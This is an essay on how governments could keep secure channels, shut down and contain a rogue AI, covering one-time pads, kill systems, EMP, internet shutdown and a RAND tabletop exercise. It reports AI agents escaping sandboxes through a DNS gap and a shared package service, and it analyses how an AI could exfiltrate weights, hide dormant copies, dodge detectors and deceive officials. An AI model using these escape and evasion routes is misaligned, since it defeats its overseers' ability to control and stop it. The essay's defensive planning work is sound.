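An attack can be a real mathematical advance and still be useless in practice. Suppose the old attack on a key of length n takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes n¹⁰⁰. The new attack is much faster for very long keys, but it doesn't become faster than the old one until n reaches about 996, where both take about 2⁹⁹⁶ steps, a number with 300 digits.

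NIST (2026), the agency that sets America's civilian cryptographic standards, assessed Anthropic's results and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Anthropic now trusts the methods behind those standards slightly less, and said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Governments are hurrying to adopt these methods because the older ones have secret weaknesses, which Anthropic was among the companies to find.

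AI had already found flaws in newer methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, reports that researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature method meant to resist quantum computers, and to improve an attack on a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted, thought AI had become good at this at the best possible time, because engineers are already replacing the old methods and can drop weak candidates before anybody relies on them. He said this would not hold if AI undermines every hard problem that cryptography could rely on, or if we live in "Minicrypt", a world where public-key encryption is impossible.

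Minicrypt is the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world in which some calculations are easy to do and hard to reverse, but no public-key encryption is secure. Officials who had never met could not exchange secrets there. They could still check who had signed an order, because signatures need only a calculation that is hard to reverse. NIST has approved a signature standard, SLH-DSA, that relies on hashes instead of lattices. An office could sign important orders with both a hash-based and a lattice-based signature, so that a forger would have to break both. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the ability to replace an algorithm quickly is a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm.

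### Alice, Bob and AIvan

In a 2025 report, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater considered how to protect a message from an AI that can break much more than today's cryptography. Their paper *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* summarises the report. They look for limits that apply to any attacker, however intelligent, such as the amount of computation a problem requires or the difficulty of moving physical objects. In their example, Alice wants to send Bob a message without an AI called AIvan intercepting it. AIvan gains more and more abilities, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and Alice and Bob add another layer of defence each time.

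| What AIvan can do | What Alice and Bob add | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find keys on a networked computer | They move the keys offline | Somebody carries a key out, or malware in |
| Pick up radio signals from the offline computer | They shield it with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves | AIvan deceives or pays a person with access |
| Break the mathematics of today's public-key methods | They adopt post-quantum algorithms | AIvan finds a weakness in these too |
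| Break any method that relies on a hard problem | They use a one-time pad made from true randomness | Somebody copies the pad or uses it twice |

Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that with each layer, AIvan needs more time, computing power or energy to break the channel, and somebody is more likely to notice the attempt. They don't claim that the layers make the channel unbreakable, and they call their argument a hypothesis that still needs testing.

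*Governable AI* (2025) makes the bolder claim that ordinary cryptography holds against any level of intelligence, as long as its assumptions are valid and nobody leaks the keys. Even an infinitely intelligent AI would then have to try every key. If each of the world's eight billion people contributed a fast 128-core computer, finding one 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years. But an intelligent attacker would try to break the assumptions instead. Those the paper considers well established include the difficulty of factoring and of elliptic-curve problems, which the December discoveries may have weakened.

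Zhang (2026), in *What AI Cannot Solve*, asks whether cryptographers could build on problems that no computer can ever solve. This is difficult because a problem is unsolvable if no program can solve every case of it, but an attacker has to solve only the case that protects a particular key. With public-key encryption, AIvan can always look up the public key and try private keys until one matches, so no public-key method can be secure against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power, as *Quantum cryptography* (2008) emphasises.

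### How a one-time pad works

With a one-time pad, AIvan could try the right key without knowing it was right. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the order HOLD. They already share a random key, DTGY, and number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25. Alice adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the order, starting again at A after Z, and sends the result, KHRB. Bob subtracts the key and gets HOLD.

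AIvan can try all 456,976 keys on KHRB, but this only produces every possible four-letter message once. The key DTGY gives HOLD, and the key FZAX gives FIRE. Alice chose her key at random, so these two keys are equally likely, and AIvan can't tell which she used. If it thought there was a 90% chance that the order was HOLD before seeing KHRB, it should still think so afterwards. The American mathematician Claude Shannon called this perfect secrecy, and in the 1940s he proved that the one-time pad has it.

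Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires a key as long as the message, as *Relativistic quantum cryptography* (2015) explains. If Alice had only 1,000 keys to choose from, AIvan could try them all on KHRB and rule out any order that didn't appear among the results.

Alice must never use the same part of the pad twice. If she did, AIvan could subtract one coded message from the other, which would cancel the key and leave the difference between two messages in ordinary language. Codebreakers can often separate the two. The Soviet Union duplicated some of its pads during the Second World War, and American codebreakers eventually read all or part of about 3,000 messages.

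Even if Alice uses the pad correctly, AIvan can still change her order. Suppose AIvan controls the line and rightly guesses that KHRB stands for HOLD. It works out how far each letter of HOLD is from the matching letter of FIRE, shifts KHRB by the same amounts and sends Bob the result, IBXC. Bob subtracts the pad, DTGY, and reads FIRE.

### Adding a tag that AIvan can't forge

Mark Wegman and Lawrence Carter, two computer scientists at IBM, published a remedy in 1981. In its simplest form, Alice and Bob share two more secret random numbers, a and b, and Alice sends each order m with a tag:

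tag = (a × m + b) mod p

Here p is a prime number, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. Suppose p is 101, a is 37 and b is 58. For order number 7, Alice calculates 37 × 7 + 58 = 317. Dividing by 101 leaves a remainder of 14, so she sends 7 with the tag 14. Bob does the same calculation and accepts the order because the tags match.

AIvan sees order 7 and its tag, 14, and wants to send order 8 instead. The correct tag would be 51, but AIvan can't work that out. For every possible value of a, there is one value of b that would have given order 7 the tag 14, and each of these pairs gives order 8 a different tag. All 101 tags are equally likely, so AIvan has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing correctly, however intelligent it is.

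A real system would use a prime number about 39 digits long. It would split a longer order into blocks, multiply each block by a successive power of a, and add the results together with b. The chance of forging a one-kilobyte order would then be at most about 1 in 5 × 10³⁶. Alice can keep using the same a, but she needs a fresh b for each order, which takes 16 bytes of random key. The fresh b also stops AIvan from resending a genuine order later, because Bob will already have crossed off that b.

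Unlike a signature, one of these tags can't prove to a third person what Alice ordered, because Bob needs a and b to check it and could have used them to make it himself. To reach agreement, a group of officials who had only tags would therefore need more than two-thirds of its members to be loyal, the same threshold as for a group without signatures.

### How long would a pad last?

A 256-gigabyte drive can fit on a keyring. Filled with random key, it would cover about 252 million one-kilobyte orders, each with a 16-byte authentication tag. An office that sent 1,000 orders a day would take about 690 years to use it up. The drive could instead cover about eight years of continuous speech at 8 kilobits a second. If the orders didn't have to be secret, only the tags would use up key, and the drive would last for 16 billion orders.

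Storage used to be the main obstacle to using one-time pads. In *Practical, scalable alternative session encryption using one-time pads*, Abel (2012) recalls when a five-megabyte disk cost $5,000. At that price, 256 gigabytes would have cost $256 million. He argues that cheap storage has made pads practical even for homes and schools. Most people still don't use them, because somebody has to make, deliver and guard so much key material. *Information and Computation* notes that this burden has confined pads to highly valuable messages, but an order to shut down data centres during an emergency would qualify.

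Governments have used pads in this way before. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. Each encrypted its messages with one-time tapes that it delivered through its embassy in the other's capital. The two governments had good reason to distrust each other, but they could exchange tapes without revealing how their secret ciphers worked.

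Alice and Bob would still have to generate the pad carefully. If AIvan controls the device that generates the random numbers, it can make them predictable, and Shannon's proof no longer applies. Alice and Bob can guard against this by adding the outputs of several devices from different manufacturers. The sum is random as long as one device works properly and the others can't adjust their output to cancel it.

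Officials would also need to encrypt and decrypt on computers that AIvan hasn't compromised. For a short order, they could use pencil and paper instead. Used key is harder to destroy on a drive than in a notebook, because many drives keep old copies of data that their owner has tried to overwrite. Officials would probably do better to crush the drive.

### Couriers and meetings

A courier is too slow to carry orders during an emergency. But if he delivers a pad a month beforehand, Alice and Bob can exchange orders instantly over any line that still works, even one that AIvan is listening to.

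AIvan might bribe the courier or copy the drive while he slept. Alice can guard against this by sending two drives of random numbers with different couriers and telling Bob to add the two together to get the pad. Either drive is useless without the other. If AIvan has an independent 1% chance of copying each drive, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the pad.

If 200 offices all need to talk to each other, each pair needs its own pad, which makes 19,900 pads. If one control room sends all the orders, it needs only 200, one for each office. Twenty couriers who each visited two offices a day could deliver them in a working week. However, anyone who took over the control room could then forge orders to every office. A government could reduce this risk with a second control room, 200 more pads and a rule that offices obey only orders with valid tags from both.

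Face-to-face meetings are useful for the same reason the courier is. The prankster who posed as Umerov would have had far more trouble fooling two people in the same room who had already met Umerov. But a minister who gives each visitor 20 minutes can see only 24 people in an eight-hour day. Handing over pads would be a better use of her time than confirming orders, because pads from one meeting can authenticate millions of later messages.

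### Requiring several people to approve

None of this helps if AIvan can deceive or blackmail Alice, since she will then use her genuine pad to send a harmful order. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels", meaning routes around the technical defences. They argue that an AI can't be sure of persuading anyone and risks detection when it tries. They add that requiring several people to approve an action makes persuasion harder.

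Requiring more approvals also makes it harder to issue genuine orders in time. Suppose AIvan has a 10% chance of deceiving any one official, and each official has a 90% chance of being reached in time to approve a genuine order.

| Who must approve | Chance that a false order passes | Chance that a genuine order passes in time |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 10% | 90% |
| Both of two | 1% | 81% |
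| All of three | 0.1% | 73% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 97% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 99% |

Requiring approval from any three of five officials is safer than relying on one, and genuine orders are also more likely to be approved. The calculation assumes that AIvan has to deceive each official separately. If all five rely on the same faked satellite picture, they may all approve the same mistake. AIvan could also keep trying, and with 100 independent attempts it would have about a 58% chance of getting at least one false order past three of the five. But most attempts would fail, and each failure gives officials another chance to notice that something is wrong.

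Officials can build such a rule into the key itself, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key for a shutdown order is 42. A trusted clerk draws a line with a random slope that crosses the vertical axis at 42, and gives three officials one point each: (1, 47), (2, 52) and (3, 57). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the key. One official alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use remainders, as Wegman and Carter did, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key, even to a superintelligence.

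### Why the defences might still fail

Human attackers have already got past most of the safeguards on the RAND ladder. Iran kept the computers that controlled its centrifuges at Natanz off the internet, but the Stuxnet worm reached them anyway, probably on a USB stick, and damaged about a thousand centrifuges. A Faraday cage blocks radio waves, but it doesn't stop an employee from leaving with a key written on paper. An attacker can also get around encryption by deceiving the person who holds the password. If people with ordinary intelligence can do this, we can't assume that the same safeguards would stop a superintelligence.

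Vermeer and Heitzenrater could reply that they promised only to make attacks slower and easier to detect. Stuxnet fits this description, since it took a large team a long time to develop and security researchers eventually found it. But an AI might do the same work in days, and discovering an attack after the damage is done helps defenders little.

Nobody knows how persuasive a superintelligence would be. In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and tried to persuade volunteers over text chat to release him. Some did and others refused. A single gatekeeper is therefore not enough, but the refusals give some support to requiring an AI to persuade several people in turn. However, Yudkowsky was human and had only a couple of hours with each volunteer.

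Upgrades also take years. According to Matishak and Martin, an executive order of June 2026 requires organisations to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods for exchanging keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish. AI can improve a lot in that time, as it did against AISI's test networks between April and December 2026. Some organisations can upgrade much faster. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, but few organisations have as many skilled engineers. Soghoian warns that rushed upgrades can take important systems down.

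Protecting all of society this way looks unrealistic, at least in the next few years. Power stations, hospitals, water companies and banks would each need their own offline keys, trained staff and backup approvers, and many of their managers don't believe the danger is real. Even perfect cryptography wouldn't protect them from an AI that made a new weapon.

But a government could protect a few hundred links between its leaders, military commands, electricity companies and largest data centres much sooner. The pads are cheap, couriers could deliver them in weeks, and their security doesn't depend on an algorithm that AI could break. The hardest part would be persuading busy officials to guard the drives and practise using them for an emergency that might never come. Officials would also need telephone lines or radios that still worked if an AI cut the ordinary networks, or if the government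 shut down the internet itself.

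## Could a government shut down an AI that had escaped?

Once officials have a channel they can trust, they can order a shutdown, but someone must still be able to carry it out. Shutting the AI down is easiest when it runs only in data centres whose owner also wants to stop it. Even then it can take hours, as OpenAI found in September 2026.

### An AI in a known data centre

On 20 September an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox that should have kept it offline. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the agent used a gap in the network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the gap was in the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to look up the numerical address behind a website's name.

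An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The delay seems to have come from OpenAI's systems rather than resistance by the agent.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause. This was its second halt in three months, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, and OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again. On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company said it now trains its frontier models without any internet connection and tests its barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

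OpenAI has also built a faster way to stop a model. *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), when a monitor finds something dangerous, it sends Control Room the job's number. The next time that job requests output, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and rejects the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly reuses recent permissions, a delay OpenAI is trying to remove.

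If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request, so an AI gains nothing by attacking the system. It works like giving technicians orders to cut the power unless an officer arrives by noon, since stopping the officer would not keep the power on.

When a stop takes 35 seconds, the slowest part is noticing the problem. Suppose an AI's weights fill a terabyte and it finds a connection that can send 10 gigabits a second. In 35 seconds it could send about 44 gigabytes, less than a twentieth of the file. But if the alert took 12 minutes, as in September, the AI could send about 940 gigabytes before the stop took effect. The September agent's route through DNS would have been much slower. At 100 kilobytes a second, sending a terabyte would take nearly four months.

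Control Room covers OpenAI's research on frontier models, while the services OpenAI sells have separate shutdown procedures. Before releasing a new model to the public, OpenAI lets its staff use it for ordinary work, where it can access the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI regards this internal use as a big change in risk. A hostile model with that access might be able to alter the software meant to stop it.

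Control Room also couldn't stop a copy running on somebody else's computers. OpenAI tightened its rules after models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test in July and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The agents in the test were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they used a service that stores software components to leave each other messages and reach the internet. OpenAI began its security response on 5 July, the day after the service became unstable and stopped working.

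A government that doesn't trust a company's software can cut the electricity instead. Most data centres have batteries and diesel generators that can run for a day or more after the grid is disconnected, so somebody also has to stop the generators or open the breakers between them and the computers. If technicians at the site are willing to do this, the chips will stop running however intelligent the AI is.

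However, a popular AI model runs in many buildings at once. Stan, citing a Bloomberg report, notes that companies spread large models across data centres around the world, some of which they may not control, so that no single failure can stop the service. To shut the model down, a government would have to get people in several countries to act at about the same time, and it might not have the legal authority to order them to.

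### Nuclear explosions above the atmosphere

If an AI has copied itself to computers around the world and nobody knows which ones, a government does not know where to send technicians to shut it down. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme measures that one government could, in principle, take quickly and on its own: high-altitude nuclear explosions, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI that attacks the rogue one.

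A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere causes no blast damage on the ground, but its gamma rays knock electrons loose from the thin air below. As these electrons curve through the Earth's magnetic field, they give off an intense pulse of radio waves. Wires and circuits pick up the pulse as an aerial would, and the voltage can destroy chips. Over the next few minutes the explosion also disturbs the magnetic field, which drives currents through long power lines and can burn out transformers.

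In 1962 the United States tested this by exploding a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The electromagnetic pulse put out about 300 streetlights in Honolulu, roughly 1,400 kilometres away, though most of the city's lights stayed on. A bomb at that height has a line of sight to the ground for about 2,200 kilometres in every direction, so the pulse from a single bomb could reach nearly all of the contiguous United States.

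The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion can reach a computer without destroying it. Vermeer estimates that a government would need 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States with strong pulses, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. At that rate, covering all the world's land would take about 1,500.

Hitting a tenth of the world's land with nuclear pulses might be enough to reach most AI chips, since data centres cluster around a fairly small number of cities. But if officials know where the chips are, they would do better to send soldiers or drop ordinary bombs. Nuclear pulses make most sense when officials don't know where the AI is, and then the pulses need to cover far more land.

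The plan also assumes that the AI hasn't protected itself. A Faraday cage would shield a computer from the pulse, so an AI that expected an attack could have helpers put a few servers inside such cages, with their own generators.

Russian and Chinese officers would see dozens of missiles taking off and have only minutes to decide whether they were under attack. The United States would have to convince them that the missiles were aimed at an AI, at a time when an AI might be forging that kind of message. Even if they believed it, hospitals, water pumps and food warehouses under the pulses would lose power, many for a long time, because large transformers are slow to replace. A government would probably choose this only if it thought the alternative was something close to human extinction.

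### Switching off the internet

The internet joins more than 70,000 separate networks, which belong to telephone companies, universities, governments and others. These networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to find routes to one another. Each network announces to its neighbours which numerical addresses it can deliver messages to, and the neighbours pass this on. If a network withdraws its announcements, messages from outside can no longer reach it, even though every cable still works.

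Egypt's government cut the country off from the internet during the protests of January 2011 by ordering internet providers to shut down. Nearly all of Egypt's networks became unreachable within about half an hour and stayed that way for five days. The government could do this because only a handful of companies controlled most of the connections, and it could threaten all of them.

A government that can't give orders to foreign companies can still disrupt their networks by announcing false routes for internet traffic. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to it. The announcement spread to other countries, and much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan for about two hours. A government that did this on purpose to thousands of networks could cause chaos, but engineers everywhere would work to undo it. Since 2008, many networks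 have also started rejecting routes that fail a check against digitally signed records.

Another target is DNS, the system through which the September agent got out. Its top level consists of 13 root name servers, run by 12 operators, which tell computers where to find the directories for endings such as .com and .uk. Each server is a group of machines in many places, and there are more than a thousand machines in total. Computers also store the root servers' answers for up to two days, so websites would disappear gradually if a government shut the servers down. An AI that had saved the numerical addresses of its other copies wouldn't need DNS at all, so the shutdown would cut off most people before it cut off the AI.

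The remaining option is to cut the physical connections. Many networks meet at exchange points, which are buildings with equipment that passes traffic between them, and several hundred undersea cables carry nearly all the traffic between continents. A government could seize the exchange points on its own territory and cut cables at sea, but networks also connect through private links, overland cables and satellites. 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*, a summary of Vermeer's options, reports that disconnecting everything could be practically impossible because there are so many cables and alternative routes.

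A partial shutdown could still help. Copies of the AI on different continents might be unable to coordinate, and they would find it harder to pay human helpers or break into distant computers. But each copy would keep running, and one with a few thousand chips could use the time to design a weapon or work out how to reconnect.

A shutdown would also hinder the people searching for the copies. In October 2021 Facebook accidentally disconnected its own network from the internet and took about six hours to recover, partly because its engineers' usual tools relied on that network. A government would face this problem on a much larger scale, and officials would depend on backup radios and telephone lines to coordinate the search and later to order everyone to reconnect.

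### Sending one AI after another

The third option is for a government to release a specialised AI while leaving the power and the internet on. This AI could find and delete copies of the rogue AI, or perhaps spread through the same computers and use up the processing capacity that the rogue AI needed.

An unknown programmer tried a simple version of this in August 2003. The Blaster worm was spreading through a flaw in Windows, and the programmer released a second worm, Welchia, that used the same flaw to delete Blaster and install Microsoft's repair. Blaster did nothing to resist removal, but Welchia's search for more computers still created so much traffic that it clogged networks, and for many organisations Welchia was about as bad as Blaster.

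A contest between two AIs would depend on which worked faster, and a small difference in speed could decide it. Suppose there are 1,000 rogue copies, and each day their number grows by 10% before the AI hunting them deletes some. If it deletes 15% of the total each day, about 133 copies are left after 30 days, but if it deletes 8%, there are about 1,430.

The government would also have to keep control of the hunter. According to 112.ua, the rogue AI could try to exploit such a system, and it might already be too late by the time officials considered using one. To win, the hunter would need to be good at breaking into computers, hiding and adapting to an intelligent opponent, which are the same abilities that made the rogue AI dangerous. A narrow system that could only recognise and delete one particular set of weights would be safer, but the rogue AI could defeat it by slightly changing its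 own weights.

Governments could reduce this danger by building and testing the hunter beforehand, and by running it only on computers whose owners had agreed. It would then be closer to antivirus software than to a worm. But it would miss copies on the computers of anyone who refused, including the rogue AI's human helpers.

### Finding every copy

Suppose investigators have a 99% chance of finding each copy of a rogue AI, and whether they find one copy tells them nothing about the others. The chance that they find all of n copies is

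0.99ⁿ

If investigators have a 99% chance of finding each copy of the AI, independently of the others, their chance of finding every copy is about 90% for 10 copies, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. On average they would miss 10 of the 1,000, and a single remaining copy might be enough for the AI to start again. To have a 90% chance of finding all 1,000, their chance of missing any given copy could be no more than about 1 in 9,500.

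Delay makes it harder to find every copy. Suppose each copy takes a little over two hours to send a terabyte of weights to another server, and every copy keeps doing so. One copy could become 16 in about nine hours and 1,024 in 22. Investigators who started after nine hours would have about an 85% chance of finding every copy, but those who started after 22 hours would have almost no chance. In practice, the AI would probably run out of suitable servers before doubling ten times, and owners might notice that someone was using their machines.

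If a second search were independent of the first, the chance of missing a given copy twice would be 1 in 10,000, and the chance of finding all 1,000 copies would rise from 0.004% to about 90%. But a copy that one search misses is probably well hidden, so a second search using the same methods would probably miss it too.

In reality, copies that share a data centre or an electricity grid can be shut down together. Suppose all 1,000 copies run in 20 data centres, and officials have a 99% chance of finding and disconnecting each one. The chance of stopping every copy is then 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If all 20 data centres depend on one electricity grid and none has a generator, a government with a 90% chance of shutting down the grid has a 90% chance of stopping all the copies, whether there are 1,000 or a million.

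A powerful AI needs a lot of hardware. A terabyte of weights fits on a pocket-sized drive, but running them quickly takes a server with something like eight of the best AI chips, which uses as much electricity as several homes. An ordinary laptop reading the weights from such a drive might need minutes to produce each word. The AI could make a smaller version of itself that ran on home computers, but that version would presumably be less capable. Governments could also use this dependence on chips to prevent an escape, by controlling who gets them.

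Shared dependence can also help the AI. Suppose investigators rely on one scanning program, which has a 99% chance of recognising the AI's disguise. If it works, they find all 1,000 copies, and if it fails, they find none. They still miss an average of 10 copies, as before, but their chance of finding every copy rises from 0.004% to 99%. However, there is now a 1% chance that they miss every copy and perhaps believe the AI is gone. A government would do best to attack something that every copy needs, such as electricity, and to search in several unrelated ways.

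### Why a contained AI can come back

Containment means stopping a rogue AI from spreading and acting, even if some copies remain. Removal means getting rid of every copy, including those on disconnected drives, which use no power and send no data. Switching off the power grid would stop the copies from running but wouldn't delete any of them.

Conficker, a worm that began to infect Windows computers in November 2008, shows that cutting off a program's instructions can be much easier than removing every copy. Each day, infected machines tried a new list of website names, looking for instructions from the worm's author. A group of companies and researchers worked out the lists in advance and registered or blocked the names, so the author largely lost control of the machines. But the group couldn't make millions of owners clean their computers, and two years later the worm was still on millions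 of them. The remaining copies did limited harm because Conficker did very little without instructions.

Because a rogue AI wouldn't need instructions, Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the response into two stages. Officials first contain the AI, which means stopping it from operating freely but not necessarily destroying it. They then have to eliminate the threat before they relax the containment, because restoring power and networks too early would let the AI operate freely again. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI might survive by leaving dormant copies on many devices, or by deceiving or persuading people.

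Officials would therefore find it much harder to end a shutdown than to begin one. They could reconnect one region at a time, after wiping or replacing its AI servers, and watch for signs of the AI before moving on. But some of those servers would be in countries that refused to let anyone inspect them. A government could also leave dormant copies alone and watch the large data centres they would need to be dangerous. It would have to keep watching for as long as anybody might have a copy and enough chips to run it.

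### How much damage is worth accepting?

A government needs a way to decide how drastic its response should be. Gruetzemacher splits the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control into two kinds of case. If regaining control would be extremely costly, officials need a plan to contain the AI, remove it and recover afterwards. If regaining control would be impossible, no such plan will work, so people can only prepare beforehand, hoping to turn an impossible case into an extremely costly one.

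Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control, from accidental ones. An accident might involve many AI agents that compete for electricity or money faster than people can intervene. Disconnecting the agents from one another should end the incident, much as stock exchanges automatically halt trading after a sharp fall in prices. An adversarial AI, however, will try to get around each measure, so officials need increasingly strong ones ready.

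| Severity class | Against a hostile AI | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, sending other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a human must approve |
| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying it computing power, international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency controls on computing |
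| 2 | Shutting down power and production, accepting catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting links between their infrastructure |

Gruetzemacher puts sending other AI after an escaped one in class 0, the mildest, whereas Vermeer examines it alongside nuclear pulses. The difference may be one of scale. An AI that deletes intruders on a company's own network belongs in class 0, but one that spreads through strangers' computers around the world looks closer to class 2.

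Containment in this framework targets five kinds of infrastructure that an AI needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. It could survive in one region with only some of these. An AI with its own small power station and a building full of chips could last for years without a factory, until the chips wore out. The framework mostly doesn't cover how officials would detect the AI and confirm what they were dealing with, and they might have to choose a class within hours. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises that rehearsed a decision of this kind.

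Gruetzemacher argues that officials will be readier to order a drastic shutdown if they know society can survive it. Let q be the chance that the AI will cause a catastrophe if nobody stops it, s the chance that the shutdown works, L the harm from the catastrophe and C the harm from the shutdown. Shutting down does more good than harm on average if

q × s × L > C

If the catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm, and a blackout would do 100 but have a 50% chance of preventing it, officials should order the blackout once they think the chance of catastrophe is above 2%. If better preparation cuts the harm from a blackout to 20 units, the threshold falls to 0.4%. Officials could then act on much weaker evidence, and so probably earlier, when the AI has made fewer copies of itself.

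Much of that preparation is ordinary emergency planning. If hospitals keep three days of diesel and investigators need ten days to check a country's data centres, the blackout will either kill patients or end before the investigators finish. Two weeks of diesel would avoid both. Gruetzemacher gives priority to food, medicines and backup power, and thinks governments could agree on these more easily than on slowing AI development. These preparations would also be useful in a flood or a war.

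A government willing to act on weaker evidence will order more shutdowns by mistake. An AI or a foreign government could fake the evidence to provoke one. Preparation reduces the harm from each mistake, but officials would soon lose the public's trust if they turned off the power every few months.

Preparation could also make recovery possible, though costly, in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible. Gruetzemacher's examples include physical switches for shutting down energy infrastructure quickly and hardware that stops robots from acting without cryptographic authorisation. These rely on the kind of limits that Vermeer and Heitzenrater look for. During a crisis, though, nobody would know whether recovery was impossible or only extremely costly. Officials should probably assume it is possible, since they lose little by planning for a recovery that turns out to be impossible.

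Gruetzemacher expects good preparation to deter an AI as well, because an AI that expects people to contain it has less reason to try to take over. Unlike a threat, this doesn't require the AI to fear anything, since preparation reduces what it expects to gain from defiance rather than increasing what it expects to lose. But an AI that could wait might hide until it was more capable or people had grown careless.

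Defences at the target also work no matter who controls the AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that confining an AI at its source does not stop a company or a hostile state from using an obedient superintelligence to seize power, but a power station that can resist an AI's attack can also resist theirs. However, the operators would have to protect every important target against attacks that nobody has yet thought of, while the attacker would need to find only one weakness they had missed.

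## How prepared are governments for such an emergency?

Under Gruetzemacher's framework, officials might have to choose within hours how drastically to respond to a rogue AI. In spring 2025, RAND began putting that decision to groups of officials and analysts in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, with different players and almost the same scenario each time.

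The format allows 10 to 16 players and takes two hours. The players acted as the principals committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security advisor. Across the four sessions, current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, including 11 in the last session, and analysts filled the other 33.

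### An attack nobody could explain

In the first turn, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power. Intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world, but nobody knew who was responsible.

The players' response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help, so the players had to decide whom to blame before choosing a response.

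Suppose the committee thinks there is a 50% chance that China launched the attack. If it mobilises against China and is wrong, the harm is 100 units, because it has lost a partner and might have started a war. If it cooperates with China and is wrong, the harm is 60. The expected harm is 50 from mobilising and 30 from cooperating, so the committee should cooperate even if China is its leading suspect. If another day of analysis would settle the question and the delay would add only 10 units of harm, the committee should wait. But a day's delay could do much more harm if the attackers were AI agents copying themselves.

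An attacker can also plant false evidence. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that pointed to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A rogue AI would benefit if the United States and China blamed each other.

The players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also worried that further attacks might follow, which made them more willing to take aggressive and disruptive measures.

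### What the players found missing

The second turn took place a week later. The players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack, spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents didn't communicate and nobody knew what they wanted, so the players had no basis for a threat or an offer. Many thought the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

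| What the players wanted | Why they wanted it | Sessions that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| A way to shut down selected machines | To stop infected robots, vehicles and control systems without stopping everything | All four |
| A way to attack the rogue agents | To do more than defend, from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulses | All four |
| Backups for finance, food and health care | To replace systems too badly compromised to repair | All four |
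| A private channel to China | To coordinate against the agents | All four |
| A plan for talking to the public | To prevent panic and tell people how to help | Two |
| Secure communications | To coordinate when the agents might control the telephone network | One |

The players weren't sure the government could shut down selected machines. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, and many of the robots might be imported, so officials would also need help from foreign companies. When they tried to decide what to unplug first, they resorted to the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is far too broad for setting priorities.

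They also disagreed about what civilians should do. Some thought the government might ask people to destroy dangerous machines, as a kind of civil defence. Others replied that people might destroy machines the government needed to end the crisis.

Secure communications came up in only one session, although every session recommended responses that depended on coordinating with companies and foreign governments. The players could talk to each other freely and took their briefings as genuine, so the sessions didn't test how much trusted channels matter. A better test would cut off some players' telephones and give others forged orders.

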